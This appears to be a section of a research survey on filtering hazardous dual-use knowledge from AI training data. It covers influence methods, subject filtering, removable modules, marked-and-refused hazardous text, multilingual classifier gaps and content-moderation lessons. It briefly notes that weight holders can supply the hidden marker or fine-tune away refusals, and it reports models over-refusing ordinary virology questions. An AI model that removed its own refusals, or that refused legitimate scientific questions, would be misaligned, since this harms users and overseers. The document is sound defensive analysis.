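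Early results are mixed. In a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe trying to remove unwanted behaviours from an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents by their estimated influence on it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest.

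Four methods of ranking documents for removal were tested: influence functions, which estimate how the model would change without a given example; a linear probe on the model's activations; a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning; and a language model that read each document. For most behaviours, with refusal the main exception, none of these worked better than removing documents at random. Only about 0.2% of documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the documents didn't make the model say it less. Removing all bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

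Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like text brought them out. Training on coding problems alone increased all of the behaviours to some extent, except refusal.

They had also tested the methods on an easier problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method then chose 6,000 documents to remove:

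| Method | Share of removed documents that were risky advice | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each document | 97.3% | 0% |

The method designed to measure influence did little better than chance, while a language model that simply read the documents did best. But all the harmful documents were about finance, so a method could have done well partly by recognising the subject. The language model was instructed to ignore the subject, though it might not have done so completely.

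*Concept Influence* (2026) estimates how much each example affects an interpretable concept inside the model. It reports that removing the examples this method ranked highest reduced an "evil" trait more than removing those ranked highest by standard influence functions. Simpler methods based on activations gave comparable results with about a tenth of the computation.

These experiments used fine-tuning data and measured behaviour, so they don't show whether influence methods could find hazardous knowledge in a pretraining corpus. Facts about one pathogen may come from far fewer documents than a habit of speech does. But removing only the most influential papers may achieve little if others repeat the same facts.

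The amount of computation is another obstacle. Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight high-end chips to run influence functions on 25,000 documents. At that rate, the 410 million documents in the main corpus used by O'Brien and colleagues would take roughly 260,000 chip-hours, though much of the work was a preparatory step that a developer might be able to run on a sample. A developer could also train a small classifier to imitate the influence scores. But the classifier's only input would be the words, so it might learn to recognize the subject instead of the danger.

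The choice of test matters too. If the developer measures influence on WMDP answers, the filter is back to selecting by subject.

### The case for filtering by subject

There are still good reasons to filter out a whole subject. Dangerous abilities are built largely from ordinary knowledge, so a model that knows virology well may need little more to fill a gap left by a narrow filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews the early evidence and finds that filtering whole fields of science or engineering seems to produce lasting safeguards, whereas filtering niche scientific topics does not.

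A wide boundary also protects against classification errors. Suppose a developer wants to remove every text that experts would rate 8 or higher for danger on a scale from 0 to 10. A classifier estimates these ratings with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the developer removes texts with an estimate of 8 or more, the filter will miss half of those whose true rating is exactly 8. Lowering the cut-off to 6 reduces the misses to about 2%. This margin only protects against random errors, so the filter would still miss dangerous plain-language instructions that the classifier consistently rates at 1.

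The margin removes the texts between 6 and 8. These might include research on vaccines, drug resistance and the spread of outbreaks, which doctors and scientists would want a model to know. The loss is harder to justify when the filter targets a proxy for the danger, because the developer is then adding a margin to a boundary that is already too wide.

One way to limit the loss of useful knowledge is to give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, as Rathi and Radford suggest. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could add the dual-use text later without retraining from scratch.

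Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to get both versions from one training run. Like the weight-reserving method Shilov and colleagues tested, it confines each subject to a removable part of the network, called a module. The experiments used separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

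The modules still follow subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which uses this kind of design, labels every document by the dataset it came from. The virology data consists of virology papers from one database, so a vaccine study gets the same label as a paper on making a virus more transmissible. That matters less for a vaccine researcher who can have the virology module switched on, but everyone else loses the content of both papers. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

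### Marking hazardous sentences and keeping them

*Mark, Don't Erase*, the July 2026 proposal by Seunghyun Lee, Dongyoon Han and Sangdoo Yun of NAVER AI Lab, uses its markers in two steps. First, the researchers continue pretraining an existing model on biology papers with the hazardous sentences marked. Then they fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse when it isn't. The company never supplies the marker when it serves the model to the public, so the model should refuse those questions.

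In a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The average score on general knowledge, biology and virology fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP score further, to 1.9%, but also cut the average for the other subjects to 47.9%.

The model still refused too many ordinary questions. When the researchers removed the answer choices, it refused 87.9% of the WMDP questions and 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. With refusal training alone, it refused 48.2% of the virology questions.

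*Mark, Don't Erase* argues that a model needs to know hazardous material to refuse selectively. To test this, the team varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones (a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs).

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, but their model only had to separate medicine from everything else, which it could do by detecting unfamiliar material. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects within the removed field. If the same is true of virology, a filter that removes the whole subject would also make it harder to teach the model which virology questions are dangerous.

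The marker depends on a rough measure of danger. The researchers chose two groups of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and the other about clinical care, and scored each sentence by which group was closer to its meaning. This is meant to separate dangerous sentences from harmless ones within a subject, but it can still make mistakes. One marked sentence shown in the paper only lists the kinds of immune cell that control a common virus. At the setting that worked best for multiple-choice questions, the method marked 40.5% of the sentences in the hazardous papers.

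Marking also loses the main advantage of filtering, because the knowledge stays in the weights. *Mark, Don't Erase* assumes that users can reach the model only through the company's servers. Someone with the weights could supply the marker or remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

### Can a filter be precise enough?

People who work on these safeguards have publicly disagreed about how much a precise filter could achieve. An Anthropic employee wrote that removing only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do in those fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

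A researcher who had worked on filtering for small open-weight models replied that the company had left out details needed to judge this, such as how it built its filters, which tests it used, and whether it replaced the removed documents with safe text on related subjects. In the researcher's experiments, replacing removed documents with general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge, while WMDP scores still fell to near chance.

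Both could be right because their goals differed. One goal was for small models to fail a multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge, which a filter aimed at the test's topics can achieve. A company with a much more capable model wants it to give little real help with a weapon, even when it can search the web and reason at length.

The disagreement is about how much of a dangerous ability depends on text that is itself dangerous. If most of it does, better decision rules and seeds could produce a filter that removes little else. But if models can rebuild most of the ability from ordinary science, even a perfect filter for dangerous text would leave it largely intact, and developers would have to remove whole subjects or rely on other safeguards.

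## Text in languages other than English

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, filtered a main corpus of English web pages and tested the models with English questions. They report no results by language, so their experiments don't show how well the same filter would work on a multilingual model's corpus.

A gap between languages can be large and still hardly show in the overall figures. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, a fifth of them in languages other than English, and a filter has a recall of 95% on English and 40% on the rest:

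| | Hazardous | Removed | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Other languages | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |

Overall recall is 84%, but three-quarters of the missed documents are not in English. A developer who tested the filter only on English text would report 95% recall. Raising English recall to 99% would catch 32 more documents, the same number as raising recall in the other languages from 40% to 56%.

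### How English tools fail on other languages

Some entries on an English keyword list also work in other languages, because Latin species names and gene symbols often appear unchanged in a Spanish or German paper. Most ordinary scientific terms change between languages. For example, "bioinformatics" is "bioinformática" in Spanish and "Bioinformatik" in German.

The filter would need several forms of each translated term, because many languages change a word's ending with its case, gender or number, and some allow several spellings. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) wanted to delete Persian sentences that linked Albert Einstein to physics. They had to search for ten pairs of terms, combining two forms of the name with five of the word "physics". Missing forms cause more failures when a rule requires two matches. If two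 terms each have five equally common forms and the list contains one of each, a text that uses each term once has only a 1 in 25 chance of matching both.

Classifiers may score text in a new language high or low for reasons unrelated to its content, because it is unlike any of their seed documents. O'Brien and colleagues found signs of this in the final training stage, which included 28.6 million documents of instructions and answers. Many were translation exercises. The filter removed one that involved translating sentences about vector graphics, drought monitoring and a United Nations document into French. The team suggests that such exercises may be a common source of false positives, since the classifier was trained only on English.

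The filter's design probably contributed to the removal of harmless exercises that mix English and French. The English half can supply the two keyword matches that send an exercise to the classifier. The French half is unfamiliar to the classifier and may raise the score slightly, which is enough for removal at the low threshold of 0.0105. A hazardous document entirely in French may contain too few listed terms to reach the classifier, in which case the filter keeps it. O'Brien and colleagues did not count either kind of error.

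### What safety classifiers get wrong in other languages

Researchers have measured these errors in safety classifiers, which detect abuse in social media posts or harmful content in chatbot conversations. Many of these classifiers use the same kinds of model as a hazard filter, though they cover different subject matter.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) tested hate speech classifiers on 36,582 short cases that native speakers wrote in ten languages, including harmless cases that resemble hate speech. The team trained a multilingual classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, was between 0.73 and 0.85 on new tweets from the same collections, but ranged from 0.58 in Hindi to 0.72 in Mandarin on the test cases.

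The classifier flagged too much in some languages and too little in others. It passed only 40% of positive statements about protected groups in Hindi and 48% in Arabic, compared with 81% in Italian. In Arabic, it passed fewer than 10% of statements that condemned hate speech by referring to it. But it caught only 51% of hateful statements containing slurs in Polish and 43% in Spanish, even though Spanish was one of its training languages. The Hindi cases were in Latin script, so unfamiliar spelling may partly explain the poor Hindi results.

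Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained classifiers on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including Arabic, Czech, Hindi and Thai. They compared them with existing classifiers on English and multilingual versions of several tests. These are the F1 scores on two of them, RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, and MultiJail, a set of unsafe requests:

| Classifier | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, multilingual | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual |
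|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MD Judge | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion weights | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

MD Judge nearly matches PolyGuard in English but loses more than half its F1 in other languages, so a good English score can be a poor guide to how a filter performs elsewhere. Multilingual training made the drop much smaller, but not on every test. On a third test, XSafety, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 0.72 in English to 0.35.

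*SingGuard* (2026) reports precision and recall separately and finds that several classifiers flag too little in languages other than English. On the multilingual RTP-LX prompts, Llama Guard 3 had 95% precision and 29% recall. On Kumar and colleagues' test set, it had 96% precision and 58% recall, yet its accuracy was 81%. Language only partly explains this, because Llama Guard 3 did almost as badly on RTP-LX in English.

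With enough suitable training data, a classifier can perform nearly as well in other languages as in English. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.88 on user prompts in ten Indian languages, about 0.01 below its score in English. *CultureGuard* (2025) used 386,661 examples in nine languages and scored 31% higher on multilingual tests than an earlier classifier built for English.

These gains may not extend to languages outside the training data. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations in ten African languages, none of them in CultureGuard's training data. CultureGuard's F1 fell from 0.87 in English to 0.70 in these languages, and the F1 of Qwen3Guard, another multilingual classifier, fell from 0.64 to 0.30. Qwen3Guard's developers list 119 supported languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that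 classifiers with such wide coverage depend heavily on machine translations of English safety data.

### Model graders in rarer languages

Abdullahi and colleagues also tested models that read a written policy and decide whether a conversation breaks it, which is close to what a model grader does with a rubric. The policies covered subjects such as health misinformation and stereotypes. Language models wrote them, and the conversations, from questions by experts in six African countries. The team translated both with Google Translate and discarded poor translations, which left 2,307 test conversations. The F1 scores of three of the models were:

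| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Everything in an African language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Llama 3.3, O'Brien and colleagues' labelling model, scores nearly perfectly in English, but a developer could not tell from that score that it does worse in other languages. Eight of the ten models that could apply a written policy did better when the policy was left in English, so a developer should probably not translate the rubric. Some of the difference may come from errors in the translated policies.

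The average also hides differences between languages. With English policies, a selection of the models misjudged 19% of the Swahili conversations and 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. Ewe is a low-resource language, meaning little text in it is available for training models.

The evidence is mixed on whether a larger grader would help. Abdullahi and colleagues found that larger models generally handled African languages better, although the largest version of gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than the smaller one. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models grade the same material in several languages and found that their verdicts were least consistent in low-resource languages. Neither larger size nor multilingual training improved consistency. The two studies measured different things, since a grader that gave the same wrong verdict in every language would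 be perfectly consistent.

Developers also can't safely apply a reliability figure measured in English to other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an Arabic study that relied on GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on an English test, although nobody had compared GPT-4's Arabic verdicts with a person's.

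### Whether knowledge crosses between languages

Text that a filter misses in another language would matter less to English-speaking users if the model could use its contents only in that language. To test for this separation, Oji and colleagues took a 572-million-weight model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They chose 500 facts, such as where a person died, and in some runs removed Persian text about the subjects of those facts before the further training. They tested each fact with a choice of five plausible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

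| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in English |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.0% | 55.2% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 52.8% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 51.6% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 54.2% |

When the Persian text never mentioned a subject, the model had little to draw on except what it had learned in English, and its Persian accuracy was only about six points higher than that of the model with no Persian training. Some knowledge did transfer, since of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 40% right in Persian, compared with 28% for the model without Persian training. Transfer was stronger for subjects that appeared often in the English text, and close to the baseline for those that appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

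*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by following a model with 7 billion weights through its training. How well the model recalled a fact depended mainly on how often the fact appeared, whatever the language. Learning facts in English also helped the model recall some of them in languages where they were rare, especially facts involving names.

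A developer with a good English filter faces the opposite situation, in which the knowledge is missing from the English text but remains in another language. The last column of the table gives indirect evidence about this case. Including Persian text about the subjects raised English accuracy by only one point, from 51.6% to 52.6%, but most of the subjects were already common in English, so the Persian text had little to add. A direct test would remove the facts from the English text and leave them in the Persian.

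Short facts about people and places are also a poor substitute for laboratory methods. Larger models may transfer more between languages, although Oji and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger models recalled more facts without becoming much better at transferring them. That study did not control the training data. Even without transfer, people could still get the knowledge by using the model in the language of the missed text.

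The developer would therefore have to test the finished model in each language. A low score on translated questions could be misleading, because the model may simply know the language poorly. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes the same difficulty with refusals in African languages. Models often failed to help with unsafe requests because their answers were garbled or incomplete, which could make them look safer than they were.

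### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to translate every document into English and run the existing filter. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* reports that translating about 5 million web documents with a model of 32 billion weights took about 750 hours of computing on high-end chips. At that rate, translating the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus would take about 61,500 hours. Training one of their models took about 15,600 hours on the same type of chip.

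Translation also works worst for the languages where it is needed most. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, because an automatic check rated almost all the translations unusable. They kept only 98 of 388 test items in Igbo. They were translating from English, and translating into English may be easier, as the web-document researchers found in early trials.

To avoid translating the whole corpus, those researchers translated 0.1% of the text in 100 languages into English and scored the translations with a quality classifier for English text. They then trained a small classifier to predict the scores from the original text, using the output of a multilingual encoder, which represents text from many languages in a shared numerical form. Models trained on text chosen this way performed about as well as models trained on text chosen by the best existing multilingual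 filter.

Other work on quality filters also supports using one classifier for several languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a multilingual classifier selected better Chinese and Spanish text than classifiers built for each language alone. The small scoring models in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) worked in languages for which they had no labelled examples. But educational quality may be easier to recognise across languages than hazard, which can depend on whether a procedure leaves out a single quantity. The method also passes on any errors in the English classifier or the translation.

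A developer could instead translate the seed documents, which requires far less computation than translating the corpus and lets the developer reuse the English labels. To check whether the labels still hold after translation, Kumar and colleagues had three people judge each of 50 examples per language. The majority verdicts on the originals and the translations agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. Agreement between individual judges was only 0.46, so the definition of harm caused more disagreement than the translation did.

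Translated seeds can still seem more useful than they are when the test set is also translated. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of PolyGuard only on translations and another only on real conversations between people and chatbots. On a translated test set, the version trained on translations had an F1 of 0.85 and the other had 0.65. On a group of existing tests, most of them made without translation, the version trained on real conversations had slightly higher recall, 82% against 80%. A hazard filter should therefore be tested on documents that people wrote in each language, because a translated test set may only show that the filter works on translations.

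Setting a separate threshold for each language can correct a classifier only if its scores in that language are consistently too low or too high. The multilingual quality classifier gave lower scores in languages missing from its training data, but its scores still separated encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web pages. A hazard classifier with the same fault would miss too much hazardous text at the English threshold, and lowering the threshold for those languages would help.

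The quality researchers set their thresholds by keeping the best 10% of documents in each language. A hazard filter can't remove the same share in every language, because hazardous text may be much more common in one than in another. It needs labelled documents in each language to set the right threshold. If measuring recall to within 3 points takes about 385 hazardous documents, measuring it in 20 languages would take about 7,700, and some languages may not have 385.

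Someone also has to label the non-English examples. Röttger and colleagues recruited more than 120 native speakers and still found more disagreement than on an earlier English version of the test, mostly because people had not followed the guidelines. Abdullahi and colleagues could find only four volunteers to check translations, each for a different language. Labeling for a hazard filter requires knowledge of both the language and the science, so a developer may have to pair a native speaker with a biologist who works from a translation.

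Finally, a developer can drop text it can't reliably score. This removes every hazardous document in the affected languages, but their speakers get a worse model. English text can't always replace what was dropped. The Persian subjects in Oji and colleagues' test, such as historical figures, appeared a median of 284 times in the English corpus and about 40,000 times in the Persian one. After the team removed the Persian sentences about those subjects, the model answered 61% of the general questions correctly in English but only 21% of those about Persian subjects, about what guessing would give.

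Dropping only scientific and medical documents would preserve most local knowledge, but it would also remove health advice written for the language's speakers. The developer would still need a classifier that can recognise medical documents in that language.

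## What content moderation shows about enforcing written policies

Social media companies have spent about twenty years turning written rules into decisions about individual posts. Like a developer applying a hazard definition, they have far more text than people can read, and most of it is harmless. But they also hear from the people their mistakes affect, and filter builders lack this evidence about errors.

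### From a public rule to a removed post

A platform's process resembles the chain from a hazard definition to removed text, with appeal and revision added at the end:

public rules → internal guidance → reviewers' labels → classifier → threshold → action → appeal → revision

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) draws on work at Spotify to describe the early steps in enforcing a written policy. Broad principles cover the whole platform, and more detailed policies and labelling guidelines apply them to particular products. A classifier learns from reviewers' labels, and the company sets the score that triggers action. New kinds of post force the company to revise the guidelines, but relabelling all the old examples is often impractical, so the training data can reflect several versions of the rules.

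The levels can also conflict. The Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA* describes Instagram's nudity rules in 2020. (The Board is an independent body of experts whose decisions on individual posts bind Instagram's owner, Meta, then called Facebook.) A short version of Instagram's guidelines banned nudity, while a longer version allowed some images, such as mastectomy scars. Facebook's standards, which also covered Instagram, allowed nudity to raise awareness of breast cancer. The company did not tell users which document took precedence.

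Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four platforms' policies:

| Platform | Total words | Share defining violations | Share giving reasons | Share on enforcement details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 26,298 | 7% | 12% | 81% |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 26% | 19% | 55% |
| X | 9,412 | 4% | 28% | 67% |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 8% | 52% | 40% |

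Enforcement details take up more than half of each of the three longer policies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use their own judgement, because thousands of reviewers have to reach the same decisions and a classifier has to predict those decisions. Policy teams therefore keep adding rules for unusual cases. The published hazard thresholds are a few sentences long, so the decision rules for a hazard filter may need to be many times longer than the definition.

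### How OpenAI built a moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that OpenAI built to check text going into and out of its models. It covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have subcategories for severity, and each also has a subcategory for text that is acceptable despite its subject, such as sex education or a hateful statement quoted to criticise it. The team found that subcategories reduced disagreement between labellers. A hazard filter could similarly have a label for harmless text near the boundary, such as a history of a weapons programme.

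The team met labellers regularly to discuss ambiguous cases, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Violations were rare, so checking labels at random revealed little. For each category, auditors therefore checked ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The second group can reveal violations that the labellers missed, but only if the classifier caught them.

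To find rare violations for training, the team combined random samples with texts that scored high and texts that scored close to 0.5. In an experiment, they started with 6,000 labelled texts and added about 2,000 in each of three rounds, choosing each time from 500,000 pieces of real traffic. They compared this active learning with random selection:

| Label | Random selection | Active learning |
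|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| No violation | 96.57% | 59.54% |

At these rates, 2,000 randomly chosen texts would include about two on self-harm, compared with 37 if the texts were chosen by active learning. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes a similar cycle for a later classifier. For the rarest categories, Markov and colleagues also had GPT-3 write examples, which people then labelled. But their classifier got worse when they added a large amount of generated text without checking its labels.

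The classifier also learned accidental differences between its training examples. An early version scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Another gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets. The team added 69,000 synthetic examples. Many were pairs of similar sentences, one insulting a group of people and the other insulting an object, such as a blanket. The classifier's score for detecting hate, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

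Markov and colleagues looked for more such faults by deleting words from training examples for as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The same test could show whether a hazard classifier flags a page merely because it names a virus. The results would be harder to interpret for a dangerous procedure, which may contain no short fragment that is dangerous by itself.

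### Rewriting a policy until the labels agree

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to find unclear wording before a policy goes into use:

1. Policy experts write the policy and use it to label a small set of examples.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts examine the disagreements and ask GPT-4 to explain its labels.
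4. They clarify the policy and return to step 2, until they are satisfied.

The company can then fine-tune a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI estimates that the method cuts the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours, but warns that people still need to check the results for bias.

Suppose a developer wants to remove instructions for making bread. The experts flag a recipe for pizza dough, but the model passes it on the grounds that pizza isn't bread. Adding "including pizza bases" to the policy solves the problem. Other disagreements arise because an expert has misread a page or the model has failed to follow a clear instruction. If the experts change the policy after every disagreement, they may fit it to one model and one small set of examples, so they need new examples for the final check.

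Repeated rewriting can also change what the policy covers. If a model keeps misapplying an exception, the easiest way to improve agreement is to drop the exception. Palla and colleagues warn that platforms may come to favour rules that language models can apply easily over rules that suit their users. A hazard definition could likewise narrow until it covers only what the filter can detect.

Chakrabarti and colleagues use a related method, "binocular labeling", that needs fewer expert labels. They have a language model reword the whole policy without changing its meaning. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 then labels the same texts under both versions, and people review only the texts whose labels differ. The team revises the policy and repeats the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

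This uses a known weakness of model graders, which is that their labels can change with the wording. A text whose label changes probably falls where the policy is unclear. But nobody reviews the texts that get the same label under both wordings, so if the tool treated all virology as dangerous both times, the mistake would go uncorrected.

### Models that read the policy at run time

A conventional classifier needs new labels and more training whenever the policy changes. Several companies now offer models trained to apply whatever policy the user puts in the prompt. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models of this kind, called gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with other models:

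| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion weights | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| OpenAI's internal model for the task | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion weights, without the extra training | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |

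In the first test, the model received several policies at once, and its answer for a text counted as correct only if its verdict on every policy matched the reference label. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that applied each policy correctly 93% of the time would score only 48%.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which fits Chen and colleagues' experience with a prompted grader and a trained classifier. It also reports that the gpt-oss-safeguard models are too slow and compute-intensive to run on everything, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts its internal version checks.

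CoPE, from the company Zentropi, has 9 billion weights and answers only yes or no. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on contradictory examples by writing versions of each policy that ranged from very permissive to very strict, so the same post could violate one version and be acceptable under another. A model can't get both labels right by relying on a general idea of what hate speech looks like. A hazard grader also needs to set aside its own idea of danger. Sharma and colleagues suspected that such ideas had interfered with classifiers built on safety-trained models.

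On hate speech, CoPE had an F1 of 0.91 and GPT-4o had 0.87. On harassment, CoPE had 0.73 and GPT-4o had 0.30. The two tied at 0.84 on an outside test of hate speech. The team tested CoPE only in English, and its training method requires policies clear enough for people to apply consistently.

Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* describes a May 2026 successor to CoPE. The new model's F1 averaged 0.81 over seven subjects, compared with 0.80 for the original CoPE, 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6. Zentropi lists filtering training data among the model's uses, although none of the seven subjects is hazardous science. The company also warns that thresholds set for the first CoPE will not carry over and that policies may need rewording. A developer who replaces its grader should therefore expect to repeat much of the work of turning its definition into a prompt.

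Other models released in 2026 follow the same approach. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) offers a fast mode and a slower one that gives its reasoning before the verdict. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that treats each policy decision as a yes/no question.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this kind of model on real posts from Bluesky, many of them with images. Members of the team labelled 1,000 random posts under the platform's policy and judged 2.7% unsafe. The systems compared as follows:

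| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 with Bluesky's policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 with Bluesky's policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 with Bluesky's policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4 with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
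| Shieldstral with Bluesky's policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Shieldstral flagged 34% of the posts, even though its developers had trained it to adapt to new policies. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier trained on fixed categories, did worse than the general model it was built from, even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. The recall figures are rough because the sample had only about 27 unsafe posts.

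Adding detailed enforcement rules to the bare definitions roughly halved the share of posts the general models flagged and raised their F1 by up to 25%. But the added detail did not settle every case. When two team members judged which of two disagreeing models had made the better decision, their agreement with each other was poor, with a kappa of 0.27.

Platforms can also guide a model with past decisions. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, Gemini did about as well with typical examples of each violation (F1 0.59) as with the full policy, but the examples made Gemma about 6.5 times slower. *CaseLaw* (2026) stores past decisions in a library and labels each new item by a vote among similar cases. Moderators change the policy by changing the cases and their labels, without retraining. In a hazard filter, the documents most similar to a new one will often share its subject, so this method could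 also end up filtering by subject.

A policy written into a model's prompt is easy to change, but the effects of a change are hard to track. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini differently worded versions of a policy and had it sort requests for music playlists. Two versions reached 78.9% and 79.0% accuracy but produced different verdicts on some requests. A developer who compared only the accuracy figures would miss those differences. The researchers recommend recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it.

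Even a model that follows its policy exactly will reproduce the policy's gaps. *SingGuard* notes that such a model may label a risk safe because the active policy doesn't cover it.

### When enforcement departs from the policy

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an Instagram image showing the symptoms of breast cancer as part of an awareness campaign. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed it. The written policy allowed the image, but Facebook's systems had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in it.

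The user appealed, but Facebook discovered its mistake only after the Oversight Board took the case. Facebook restored the post in December, too late for the campaign. The Board overturned the removal on January 28, 2021, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes how the company improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. The policy already had the right exception, but the classifier could not detect when it applied. A hazard filter could fail in the same way if its rules exempted textbook material but its classifier recognised only the names of viruses.

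Some errors fall more heavily on particular groups, as the C4 blocklist's did on people writing in African American English. Classifiers can learn similar biases. Markov and colleagues found that, even after their corrections, the word "gay" could raise a text's hate score and "her" its sexual score. They cite earlier studies that trace bias to labellers' subjective judgements and to how researchers collect data. A hazard filter might treat some countries unfairly if their health websites often have to name dangerous pathogens that are common there.

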